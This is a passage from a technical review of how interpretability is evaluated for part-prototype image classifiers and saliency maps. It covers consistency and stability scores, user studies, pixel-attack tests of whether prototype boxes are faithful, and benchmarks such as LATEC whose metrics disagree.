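*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) measures agreement with people indirectly, using part annotations. The bird dataset gives the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph, such as the back, breast, eyes and legs. If a prototype stands for a bird's head, it should match the head in every photograph.

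For each prototype, the test uses all N test images of the prototype's own species:

1. Enlarge the similarity map to the size of the image and find its highest point.
2. Draw a box of 72 × 72 pixels centred on that point.
3. For each kind of part i, set oᵢ(x) to 1 if the part's marked position in image x is inside the box, and to 0 if not.
4. Average over the images: aᵢ = (1/N) Σₓ oᵢ(x).

A prototype is consistent if its largest aᵢ is at least 0.8, which means that its box contains the same part in at least 80% of the images. The consistency score is the share of a network's M prototypes that are consistent:

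S_con = (number of prototypes with maxᵢ aᵢ ≥ 0.8) / M

For stability, the tester adds random noise ξ to each image and checks whether the list of parts in the box stays exactly the same. The stability score averages the result over all prototypes:

S_sta = (1/M) Σⱼ (share of images in which o(x) = o(x + ξ) for prototype j)

Suppose a network has two prototypes, each with ten test images. The table gives the number of images in which the box contains each part.

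| | Beak | Eye | Wing | Leg | Largest share | Consistent? | Same parts after noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype A | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | Yes | 7 of 10 |
| Prototype B | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | No | 5 of 10 |

One of the two prototypes is consistent, so the consistency score is 50%. The stability score is (0.7 + 0.5)/2, or 60%.

The stability measure can be too strict. If noise moves a box just enough to include the eye as well as the beak, the image counts as a failure, although a viewer would still see a head. The measure can also be too lenient, because a box that stays on empty sky contains no parts before or after the noise is added, and so counts as stable. A prototype that always matched the sky would therefore be perfectly stable even though it was completely inconsistent.

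The PIP-Net paper uses a related measure, purity, the share of a prototype's best-matching patches that contain the same part. If nine of the ten best patches contain a beak, the purity is 0.9. Purity ignores weak matches, whereas consistency counts every test image of the species, even if the part is hidden. PIP-Net's training encourages pure prototypes. According to Schlinge and colleagues, the network receives two altered views of the same image patch, and one loss term rewards it for assigning both to the same prototype.

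### Scores for older and newer networks

The next table gives the original results on bird photographs, as percentages. The first three numeric columns are for ResNet-34, and the last gives the range over five convolutional backbones. Each Deformable ProtoPNet prototype is made of several pieces that can move relative to one another.

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy | Consistency over five backbones |
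| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1 | 10.0–21.5 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 15.1–31.6 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3 | 32.4–48.5 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1 | 39.9–61.4 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8 | 46.8–63.1 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 | 56.5–72.0 |

With ResNet-34, about 85% of ProtoPNet's prototypes did not reliably match the same part, even within a single species. Huang and colleagues point out that researchers had extended ProtoPNet to other fields on the evidence of a few example pictures.

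More accurate networks also generally had more consistent prototypes, but high accuracy did not guarantee high consistency. ProtoTree reached an accuracy of 82.2% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a large dataset of species photographs, but its consistency was only 16.4.

Part of the problem is that classification can require a network to ignore real similarities. In ProtoPNet, a prototype for the wing of a chipping sparrow has to match that wing but not the nearly identical wing of a field sparrow, although a person would match both. Huang and colleagues therefore let each prototype affect only its own species' score, which raised the consistency score using ResNet-34 from 52.9 to 67.5. They then trained the deep feature map to keep the spatial layout of an earlier layer, where each location depends on a smaller part of the image, and consistency rose to 70.6.

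More recent scores come from *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026). Its network gives each species five fixed prototype directions, at right angles to those of every other species, and learns to align image features with them. At each location, the network divides a total of 1 among the prototypes, and only each prototype's highest share counts towards the prediction.

| Network | Consistency | Stability |
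| --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |

Carretero and colleagues describe OPAL as second-best on both measures, but their comparison leaves out both TesNet and the network from Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues' network had higher consistency than OPAL on all five backbones, though OPAL's stability is higher than any in the original results. The comparison also reuses the ResNet-152 figures for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool, so some of OPAL's lead over these networks may come from its newer backbone.

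LucidPPN's consistency is probably high because its training uses part outlines from a separate network that finds object parts. Its prototypes therefore learn to follow parts more directly than OPAL's do.

Comparing two versions of OPAL avoids the problem of different backbones. Without competition between prototypes or the rule that only the highest share counts, consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1. Accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, so a developer who monitored accuracy alone would hardly have noticed the difference.

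### Box size and part annotations

Both scores depend on the size of the box. At 72 × 72 pixels, the box covers about 10% of a 224 × 224 image. Enlarging it can only add parts, so it cannot lower consistency. If the box were as large as the image, every prototype would be consistent as long as the same part was visible in at least 80% of the photographs.

Stability would also be perfect with a box that large, or with one so small that it never contained a marked position, because the list of parts could never change. Scores are therefore comparable only if the boxes are the same size and the photographs are cropped the same way. In a photograph cropped tightly around the bird, as in the OPAL experiments, a 72-pixel box covers less of the bird.

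The fixed box also differs from the activation box that ProtoPNet's users see, whose size depends on the similarity map. A high consistency score therefore means that the peaks fall near the same part, but the displayed box might still cover half the bird.

The annotations also introduce errors because they mark each part with a single point. A box on the tip of a wing may miss the point for the wing. The beak and eyes are close together, so a box on the head easily contains several points, which probably gives prototypes on the head an advantage.

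Part names also don't describe colour or pattern. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of a PIP-Net prototype that combines throats and heads of different colours. A part-based score can detect that this prototype mixes throats with heads, but a prototype that matched red heads with blue ones would count as perfectly consistent if the box always contained the same part of the head.

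### Exact outlines in FunnyBirds

FunnyBirds avoids imprecise annotations because the software that draws its birds records the outline of every part. Hesse and colleagues used these outlines in 2023 to check 1,000 patches that a ProtoPNet had matched to its prototypes. Unlike the consistency score, this check compares each patch with the prototype's own training patch, which is the comparison a user sees. It assumes that different parts, such as beaks and wings, don't look alike to most people. Hesse and colleagues consider this assumption debatable for real photographs but reasonable for their simple birds.

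Only 510 of the 1,000 patches shared a part with their prototype. Of all the patches, 26.3% touched no part, and 18.5% contained four or five of the five parts.

In 263 of the 490 failures, the patch contained no parts, only background or the bird's plain body, so the box may have been in the wrong place. In the other 227, the patch contained at least one part, but none that was also in the prototype.

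The count of 510 successes may be too high. A patch that contains nearly the whole bird will share a part with almost any prototype, so up to 185 of the successes may mean very little. Opłatek and colleagues' objection to activation boxes also applies here.

In 2025, Turbé and colleagues adapted consistency and stability to FunnyBirds and replaced the fixed box with the exact outlines of the parts. In their version, a prototype covers a part if its contribution to the class score exceeds 0.1 somewhere inside the part's outline. Because many newer networks share prototypes between classes, Turbé and colleagues calculated the scores separately for each class and averaged them.

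| Network | Consistency | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIP-Net | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ProtoFM | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| ProtoViT | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The four networks differ widely in consistency but little in stability. Turbé and colleagues attribute ProtoViT's zero for consistency to prototypes that match different parts in different images. The cut-off of 0.1 may also have contributed. ProtoViT spreads its score over an average of 504 prototypes, and a prototype with a very small contribution could stay below the cut-off on every part. It would then count as inconsistent but stable, which is the pattern the table shows for ProtoViT.

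PIP-Net's perfect scores are also less impressive because it scored zero for contrastivity on the same birds. A prototype can match the same part every time without helping to explain why the network chose a particular species.

### What people made of the matches

Part annotations are only a substitute for human judgement. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people directly, in 19 online studies with 50 participants each. They tested saliency maps from Grad-CAM and BagNet, and the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Most participants had little experience of machine learning.

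The studies used two main tasks:

- In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct.
- In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible predictions and picked the one they thought was correct.

Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The table gives the results for bird photographs. The last column covers only images that the network classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

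| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct prediction picked from four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

On average, participants believed about 60% of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a claim one has just heard. They did not include a comparison group without explanations, because a hidden label with no explanation would give people nothing to judge. Some of the belief may therefore come from a general tendency to agree.

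In the agreement task, participants believed ProtoPNet's correct predictions 19.6 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 5.2 points for Grad-CAM and 3.2 for ProtoTree. ProtoPNet's explanations helped people spot mistakes, but participants still accepted more than half of its wrong predictions.

Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's similarity scores. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlation was −0.25 in one task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the other (p = 0.12). Neither was statistically significant, and the p-values are what one would expect from only about ten data points. The ProtoPNet results therefore give no sign that people and the network agree, but they are too weak to establish disagreement.

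*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these studies. It argues that people differ too much in how they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. It also objects that HIVE hid the similarity values and grouped the prototypes by class, although many of these networks do not reach decisions that way.

The second objection is fair, and it limits what we can conclude from the results about ProtoPNet's full explanations. But those explanations are long, with ten prototypes and their source images, heat maps, similarity scores and weights for a single prediction. Kim and colleagues removed most of the technical detail after pilot studies. For ProtoTree, they asked participants to make only the last two decisions in the tree. Confusion about decision trees probably didn't cause the poor results, since participants correctly answered 86.5% of the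 questions about a simple example tree.

Participants valued the explanations even though they often couldn't use them to recognise errors. They wanted a model with 6.2% higher accuracy before giving up the explanations in low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for education, and 10.9% higher in high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars.

Turbé and colleagues' 2025 user study had more encouraging results but, unlike HIVE, didn't test whether people could use the prototypes to judge a prediction. For each of ProtoFM's 77 prototypes on real bird photographs, the researchers drew 50 random images in which the prototype had contributed to the prediction, and measured how many fitted the prototype's most common category. The average was 86%, and 17 prototypes were entirely consistent.

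Some of the categories weren't parts of birds. One prototype mostly matched people in the photographs, and another matched text, such as photographers' signatures. Both would probably count as inconsistent under Huang and colleagues' score, because the dataset annotates only bird parts. Yet a person can easily recognise what both prototypes match, and Turbé and colleagues came to suspect a bias in the dataset because of the one that matched text.

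## Does spatial misalignment measure faithfulness or plausibility?

Spatial misalignment measures faithfulness, but only that of the region shown to the viewer. A prototype explanation contains more than that region, and other tests apply to the rest.

### Three claims in one explanation

In ProtoPNet's woodpecker example, a head prototype adds 7.669 points to the score for "red-bellied woodpecker". The viewer sees a box on the bird's head, a matching training patch, and the numbers. People can read three claims into this:

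- Score claim: the class score came from these similarity scores and their weights.
- Region claim: the similarity score came from the pixels in the box.
- Resemblance claim: the region in the box looks like the training patch.

The score claim holds by construction. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, therefore treat the reasoning of these networks as correct by design and hold that only the picture of the prototype may be unfaithful. Wolf and colleagues qualify this by noting that ProtoPNet's class score is a weighted sum of similarities but not of distances, because the network uses a logarithm to convert distances into similarities.

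However, the score claim is guaranteed only for the full list of prototypes, and viewers usually see a short list. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a made-up penguin classifier that has five prototypes.

| Prototype | Similarity in image A | Similarity in image B | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" |
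| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emperor beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Image A gets 47 points for "emperor" and image B gets 137, while both get 115 for "royal". The classifier labels them differently, but an explanation that shows only the most active prototype would be "royal beak, 8" for both.

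To find how many prototypes are enough, Soria and colleagues added them in order of similarity until the remaining ones could no longer change the prediction. A ProtoPNet for birds needed 239 on average, and one for cars needed 25. The average was below ten only for handwritten digits. The number also depends on the network's design. In August 2026, Soria, Grastien and colleagues reported in *Beyond L₂* averages of 314 for a ProtoPNet on birds, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net.

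One reason may be that many prototypes respond to each image. In Schlinge and colleagues' bird experiments, an average of 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes had at least a tenth of the highest similarity, compared with 68 prototypes for PIP-Net.

The 2025 paper calls nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations misleading for this reason, which seems a little harsh. The calculation lets each unlisted prototype take any value from zero up to the lowest similarity on the list, and some combinations of these values may never occur in a photograph. A list of ten prototypes is incomplete, but its similarities and weights are the ones the network used.

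### Why misalignment concerns faithfulness

A misalignment test checks the region claim. It requires a network, an image and a box, but no reference mask, part annotations or ratings. It would work just as well on images of textures that nobody could name. A network can't improve its score by matching human expectations, so the test doesn't measure plausibility.

The meaning of the box depends partly on how people read it. According to Sacha and colleagues, users usually assume that it shows the area the network responded to. If a caption said that the box only marks the highest values of an enlarged similarity map, there would be no claim about that area to test. The network would be just as sensitive to pixels outside the box, but the explanation would no longer suggest otherwise.

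The region claim also implies both that the pixels outside the box didn't matter and that the pixels inside it did. Misalignment tests only check the pixels outside. Deletion tests, such as the one Xu-Darme and colleagues ran on prototype similarities, check the pixels inside. Nauta and Seifert point out that a prototype for a car tyre will still match if the tester masks only one of four tyres, so the tester has to mask every strong match.

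Schlinge and colleagues classify their version of the misalignment test as a measure of "output-completeness", meaning whether the picture covers all the pixels relevant to a prototype. This seems to conflict with Nauta and Seifert, whose framework they follow. Nauta and Seifert say prototype networks are output-complete by design, and they discuss tests of the picture under "correctness", their term for faithfulness.

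Nauta and Seifert mean the class prediction, which the full set of similarities and weights accounts for, while Schlinge and colleagues mean the response of a single prototype, which the box accounts for only if nothing outside the box affects it. "Completeness" describes well what the test checks about the box. The test still measures faithfulness in the broad sense, because a box that omits some of what drove the similarity score misrepresents how the network produced that score.

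### Keeping only the highlighted pixels

A simpler test of the region claim is to keep the highlighted pixels, blank out everything else, and see whether the similarity changes. Sacha and colleagues use this comparison in their alignment loss, but their benchmark uses an attack instead.

The two tests are closely related because Sacha and colleagues' definition of misalignment covers every possible change outside the highlighted region, including blanking and the attack. The misalignment is above zero if either one changes the similarity map, but it could also be above zero when neither does, because some other change might.

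Zero misalignment would therefore be a very strong guarantee. It resembles what Soria and colleagues call an abductive explanation, a set of pixels such that every image with the same values there gets the same label. Zero misalignment would guarantee the same similarity map rather than the same label. Such guarantees about pixels are computationally hard to prove in general, so in practice benchmarks mostly search for counterexamples. PixPNet doesn't need this search because its design guarantees its highlighted region.

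Blanking and attacking the image can also give different results. Suppose a head prototype also responds to the bird's outline. Blanking the surroundings removes the outline completely, while an attack that can shift each pixel only slightly may leave most of it intact. The blanking test would then detect a dependence that the attack missed. But a drop after blanking could also be due to distribution shift. This comparison is inferred from how the tests work, and nobody seems to have checked it by running both tests on the same networks.

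The training results suggest that the tests are not interchangeable. Training ProtoPNet with the alignment loss alone made its highest similarity much harder to attack, but only slightly reduced the drop in accuracy.

### Pixels that can matter and pixels that did

A successful attack proves that pixels outside the box can affect the similarity score, but not that they had much effect in the original photograph. For example, a plain sky behind a woodpecker might contribute almost nothing to a head prototype's score, yet adding a carefully chosen pattern to that sky could still lower the score.

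A rough calculation shows how much more an attack can change the similarity than random noise does. Suppose there are 45,000 pixels outside the box, and changing any one of them by 1 would raise or lower the similarity by the same amount, w. An attack that shifts every pixel by 0.4 in whichever direction lowers the similarity reduces it by 0.4 × 45,000 × w = 18,000w. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 typically changes it by only 0.05 × √45,000 × w, or about 11w, because most of the effects cancel out.

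The attack's effect is about 1,700 times as large as the noise's. The larger shifts account for a factor of eight, and coordinating them accounts for the rest. Real networks are not this simple, and the measured gap for ProtoPNet, between Sacha and colleagues' attack and Schlinge and colleagues' noise, was only about sixfold. But the calculation shows how a network can do badly under the attack and well under the noise even though both results are correct.

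Which test is better depends on the question. A worst-case test is more useful to someone who needs a guarantee or expects people to tamper with images. A birdwatcher who wants to know why the network recognised a particular woodpecker would learn more from a test that makes ordinary changes to the surroundings.

However, random noise is a poor model of ordinary changes because it never replaces a branch with water, or one bird's tail with another's. A more realistic test, which neither benchmark includes, would keep the box and take the surroundings from other photographs, although the seams could add features that affect the network's output.

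To measure how much the pixels outside the box contributed, a tester must compare the photograph with a baseline. Wolf and colleagues developed ProtoPFaith, which uses Shapley values to estimate how much each pixel contributes to the distance between the image and a prototype. In principle, a tester could add up the values outside the box and report them as a share of the total, though this is not an established measure. The result would depend on the baseline, and positive and negative contributions could cancel out.

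### Aligned but implausible, and the reverse

Two hypothetical prototypes show that alignment and plausibility can come apart completely.

The first, in a network that recognises gulls, responds only to a small patch of rippled water in the corner of the image. Nothing outside its box affects the similarity, so it has no spatial misalignment. The box shows exactly what the network responded to, but a birdwatcher would reject water as a reason for choosing one species of gull over another. The training patch may look very similar, since it also shows water, but an explanation is plausible only if the part is also a sensible one to compare.

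Real networks may have prototypes like this. Schlinge and colleagues removed ProtoPNet prototypes that were not clearly tied to one class, presuming that they showed background. Accuracy on birds fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, which they take as a sign that such prototypes contribute to the classification. The drop is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the evidence is weak.

The other prototype places its box on the beak in every photograph. It would have perfect consistency, and viewers would see one beak beside another. But suppose that 60% of its similarity score comes from the beak and 40% from the rest of the bird. If an attack removes three quarters of the contribution from the rest of the bird, the similarity falls by 30% without any change to the beak. The explanation is plausible but misaligned, and comparing the box with part annotations can't reveal the problem because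 the box is always on the beak.

A prototype can also pass both kinds of test and still mislead. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment with compression artefacts, the region claim and the resemblance claim could both be true, but a viewer would be wrong to think the visible resemblance had produced the whole score.

### How a misaligned network can score well

A large box makes the test easier, and a box can be large even when the threshold is strict. Sacha and colleagues define misalignment using only the pixels in the top 10% of the enlarged similarity map, but their benchmark protects the smallest rectangle around those pixels. If the top pixels form two clusters in opposite corners, that rectangle covers nearly the whole image and leaves the attack almost nothing to change. A network with scattered similarity maps could therefore get a better score than one with compact maps.

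The size of the box also directly affects PLC, the location measure. If a square box 100 pixels wide moves 14 pixels sideways, its PLC is about 25%, while the same shift gives a box 180 pixels wide a PLC of about 14%. The published benchmark results don't show how much of the difference between networks comes from box size, so it would help if researchers reported the average box area alongside the scores.

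Saturation in the similarity function can also hide a dependence on the surroundings. PIP-Net uses a softmax, which converts the raw values at each location into shares that add up to 1. If two prototypes' raw values differ by 8, the stronger one gets a share of 0.9997. If an attack halves that difference to 4, the share only falls to 0.982, so the activation measure, PAC, would be less than 2%.

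A saturated function also gives the attack very small gradients. This may not matter much, because the standard form of the attack uses only the direction of each gradient, unless rounding errors make that direction unreliable. Nobody appears to have tested how much saturation affects the published scores. One way to test this would be to attack the raw values before the softmax and compare the results.

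The transformer version of Janusz and colleagues' ProtoQuant has a PAC close to zero, but this result is hard to interpret without knowing how the softmax was computed. Their printed formula multiplies the match between an image location and a prototype by a constant α, which they set to 0.1, before applying the softmax. Lowering the match from 0.9 to 0.4 would then reduce the prototype's term in the softmax by only 5%. However, they also write that smaller values of α make the competition between prototypes sharper, which would be true if the formula divided by α. In that case, the same term would fall by more than 99%.

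A network may also resist the attack without being local. If a prototype responds to the overall shape of a bird, small changes to individual pixels may barely affect it, but replacing the bird's body would affect it much more. The attack would then measure robustness to small changes more than independence from the surroundings. This possibility is also untested.

A good score on one measure can miss a problem that another measure detects. InfoDisent has a near-zero PAC but a poor score on the rank measure, PRC. Both results could be correct if its top similarity scores are nearly tied. For example, if the top prototype has a similarity of 1.000 and 13 others have 0.9995, lowering the top score to 0.999 gives a PAC of only 0.1% but puts that prototype behind all 13 others.

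PAC can also be low when PLC is not, as with the TesNet trained with masking augmentation. PAC depends only on the highest value in the similarity map, while the box depends on roughly the top tenth of the map, or about five of the 49 locations in a 7 × 7 grid. The box's edges can therefore move even if the highest value stays the same.

### What each test checks

| Test | Claim it checks | What it leaves open |
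| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding up the weighted similarity scores | The class score came from these scores | Whether the few prototypes on display are enough to determine the prediction |
| Finding a set of prototypes that guarantees the prediction | The listed prototypes are enough | Whether the combinations it guards against occur in real images |
| Attacking pixels outside the box | Outside pixels can't affect the similarity | Whether they mattered in the original image, and whether larger changes would matter |
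| Adding noise outside the box | Small random changes outside the box don't affect the similarity | The effect of coordinated or realistic changes |
| Keeping only the highlighted pixels | The region is enough to produce the similarity | Whether a drop comes from lost evidence or from the unfamiliar blank area |
| Deleting the highlighted pixels | Pixels inside the region affect the similarity | Whether pixels outside it also do |
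| Checking agreement with part annotations | The prototype matches the same part each time | Whether colours and patterns match, and whether that part produced the score |
| Asking people to compare the patches | The region looks like the prototype | Whether the network used the resemblance that people see |

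## Do the benchmarks agree on which explanation method is best?

Benchmarks agree on some of the worst methods but rarely on the best one. Dembinsky and colleagues count 41 groups of metrics, so a researcher can easily test a new method on only the two or three that favour it. Several studies have therefore run many metrics on the same saliency maps to see how much the choice of metric matters.

### LATEC

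*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark that scores 17 saliency methods on 20 metrics. None of the 18 earlier comparisons it reviewed had used more than four distinct metrics. LATEC covers photographs, 3D scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three networks for each. Eleven of its metrics measure faithfulness, six measure whether a map stays stable under small changes, and three measure how few pixels the map highlights. The researchers released all 326,790 saliency maps and 378,000 scores.

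Because the metrics use different scales, Klein and colleagues converted the scores to ranks. They then checked whether metrics of the same property ranked a method similarly, counting them as agreeing if the method's ranks varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, the faithfulness metrics agreed in 44% of cases and the stability metrics in 40%.

These averages combine methods with very different levels of agreement. The faithfulness metrics always agreed on Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, but agreed on Integrated Gradients itself in only 33% of cases and never on occlusion. They agreed on Kernel SHAP in 78% of cases, mostly because they ranked it near the bottom.

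The table gives some of the faithfulness ranks for images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst. "LRP attention" combines a transformer's attention weights with layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD | Mean over 11 metrics | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 3 | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Expected Gradients | 4 | 1 | 7 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
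| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 5 | 12 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| LRP attention | 6 | 4 | 1 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Score-CAM | 13 | 9 | 3 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 12 | 11 | 4 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 10 | 14.7 | 2.9 |

Across all 17 methods, the deletion ranks correlate at 0.81 with the insertion ranks but at −0.18 with the ROAD ranks. One would expect deletion and ROAD to agree, because both are removal tests. Without the three attention methods, which LATEC could test only on transformers, the correlation between deletion and ROAD falls to −0.36.

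The top six methods on ROAD all produce coarse maps. Three are from the Grad-CAM family and three are based on attention. The top five on deletion all produce fine-grained maps from gradients or similar signals. The likely reason for the difference is that ROAD's noisy averaging largely restores scattered pixels but not solid blocks.

Metrics can agree because they share a flaw. The three metrics that measure how few pixels a map highlights agreed in every case, but Klein and colleagues trust them least. These metrics treat each pixel separately, so they rate Grad-CAM's single smooth blob as more complex than the scattered dots of layer-wise relevance propagation, though most viewers would probably say the opposite.

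Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because, they say, it is consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability. That holds for images, although DeepLIFT SHAP has a better average rank for faithfulness. On point clouds, Expected Gradients ranks only in the middle of the 14 methods tested. They also found that averaging maps over noisy copies of the image did not substantially improve faithfulness, whereas in the 2018 ROAR study two variants of this idea performed far better than the other methods.

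### Different winners on different networks

LATEC's rankings mostly carried over from one dataset or network to another, with exceptions for the Grad-CAM family and layer-wise relevance propagation. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, came to the opposite conclusion after testing 11 methods with six metrics on ImageNet and ten medical datasets. The study used ResNet-50, a vision transformer, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

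The researchers ranked the methods on each metric and averaged the ranks. SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on the vision transformer, where Grad-CAM came first. Occlusion came first on CLIP, even though CLIP's image network is also a vision transformer. They conclude that both the architecture and the training objective affect which method works best.

The conclusion is plausible, but the average ranks in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* are weak evidence for it. The paper's supplement, which gives separate scores for each dataset, reports different averages from the main paper. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the main paper puts Grad-CAM first with an average rank of 2.67, while the supplement gives it 4.50 and puts Guided Backprop first with 3.83.

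Two of the six metrics also have identical values throughout the ImageNet results, so the average counts one measurement twice. Counting it once would worsen Grad-CAM's average from 4.50 to 5.20 and move it from second place to a tie for third. On two of the medical datasets, ResNet-50 put almost every test image in the same class, and every method scored 0.500 on the same two metrics.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the 11 methods (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165). Guided Integrated Gradients, a variant that chooses its path from the baseline to avoid noisy gradients, had the best deletion score (0.038) but came seventh on insertion (0.279). Over all 11 methods, the two rankings have a correlation of −0.15, compared with 0.81 in LATEC. LATEC used other methods and pooled several networks and datasets, so the figures aren't strictly comparable,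 but even the relationship between these two standard metrics seems to depend on the study.

Averaging ranks also discards the size of the differences between scores. The insertion and infidelity metrics count equally towards the average, even though insertion scores for ResNet-50 ranged from 0.149 to 0.630 and infidelity scores only from 0.075 to 0.090.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Testers can check a metric even without a known right answer. A good metric should rank meaningless maps last, give stable results, and change its score when someone deliberately damages an explanation.

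In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues applied 14 metrics to nine saliency methods and three dummy maps: random noise, the output of an edge detector, and a fixed blob in the middle of the image. They used 2,000 images from ImageNet and 2,000 from CIFAR-10.

None of the six faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three dummies low. Two removal tests ranked the random map highly on ResNet-50, and another metric ranked the central blob first on one dataset and last on the other. The blob isn't an entirely fair dummy, because a network's evidence is often in the middle of the photograph, but that doesn't explain the random map's high ranks.

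The metrics based on changing the network's weights or the explained class also tended to rate the random map highly, because a random map, like seeded noise, changes when the weights or class do.

No two faithfulness metrics correlated significantly across all the networks and datasets. Changing the replacement value alone changed the ranking of the methods on most of these metrics.

For the second check, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed statistics from psychological testing. They treated each saliency method as a test, each metric as a way of scoring it, and each image as a rater. They then asked three questions:

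- Does a metric rank the methods in the same order on every image? They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between images and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. If these were 0.40 and 0.50, α would be 0.20, and the ranking on the next image would be hard to predict.
- Do the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image?
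- Do different metrics give similar scores to the same method's maps?

Tomsett and colleagues examined metrics using a small network trained on CIFAR-10, four saliency methods and an edge detector. They found that the metrics could be unreliable for individual maps and didn't measure the same notion of faithfulness. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adapted their first two checks for its study of metrics.

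A low alpha may be correct if Grad-CAM is better on some images and Integrated Gradients on others. A high score on the second check can be misleading because deletion areas also reflect the network's confidence. The scores of all the methods may therefore rise and fall together for a reason unrelated to the explanations.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, a tool for the third check. Its standard is that results should stay stable under minor disturbances and change under severe ones. Researchers later applied this standard to the 2024 revisions of the weight-randomisation test, and Zheng and colleagues' experiment with increasingly noisy maps follows the same logic.

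### Two sound metrics with opposite results

Metrics can also disagree when none of them is faulty. Suppose a network recognises a husky from three patches of an image, which show its eyes, coat and ears. The network handles missing patches well, so there is no distribution shift. The table gives the network's confidence in "husky" for every combination of visible patches.

| Visible | None | Ears | Eyes | Coat | Coat, ears | Eyes, ears | Eyes, coat | All |
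| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The coat is fairly good evidence by itself. The eyes are weak evidence alone but add a lot to either of the other patches. One method ranks the eyes first, then the coat and ears. Another ranks the coat first, then the eyes and ears.

| Ranking | Deletion curve | Area (lower is better) | Insertion curve | Area (higher is better) |
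| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eyes, coat, ears | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Coat, eyes, ears | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.63 |

The first method ranks higher on deletion because removing the eyes from the full image lowers the classifier's score the most, while the second ranks higher on insertion because the coat gives the highest score of any patch shown alone. Both results are correct. Averaging the ranks would produce a tie and hide the interaction between the patches.

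### Why a husky, and why not a shih-tzu?

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the confusion comes from not stating the user's question. Its taxonomy sorts explanations along two axes. The first is whether an explanation is pointwise ("why a husky?") or contrastive ("why a husky and not a shih-tzu?"). The second is whether it concerns a single class, such as huskies, or a group, such as dogs.

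Suppose a network gives "husky" a probability of 0.60 and "shih-tzu" 0.30. Removing the dog's nose lowers these to 0.30 and 0.15, while removing its pointed ears changes them to 0.40 and 0.45. A deletion test would rate the nose as more important, because "husky" falls further. But only removing the ears makes the network prefer "shih-tzu", so the ears better answer the contrastive question of why the network chose "husky" rather than "shih-tzu".

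Elisha and colleagues propose four metrics for contrastive and group questions. The simplest starts from a map of the evidence for the runner-up class B over the top class A. It deletes the highlighted pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the image, and calculates the area under the curve of

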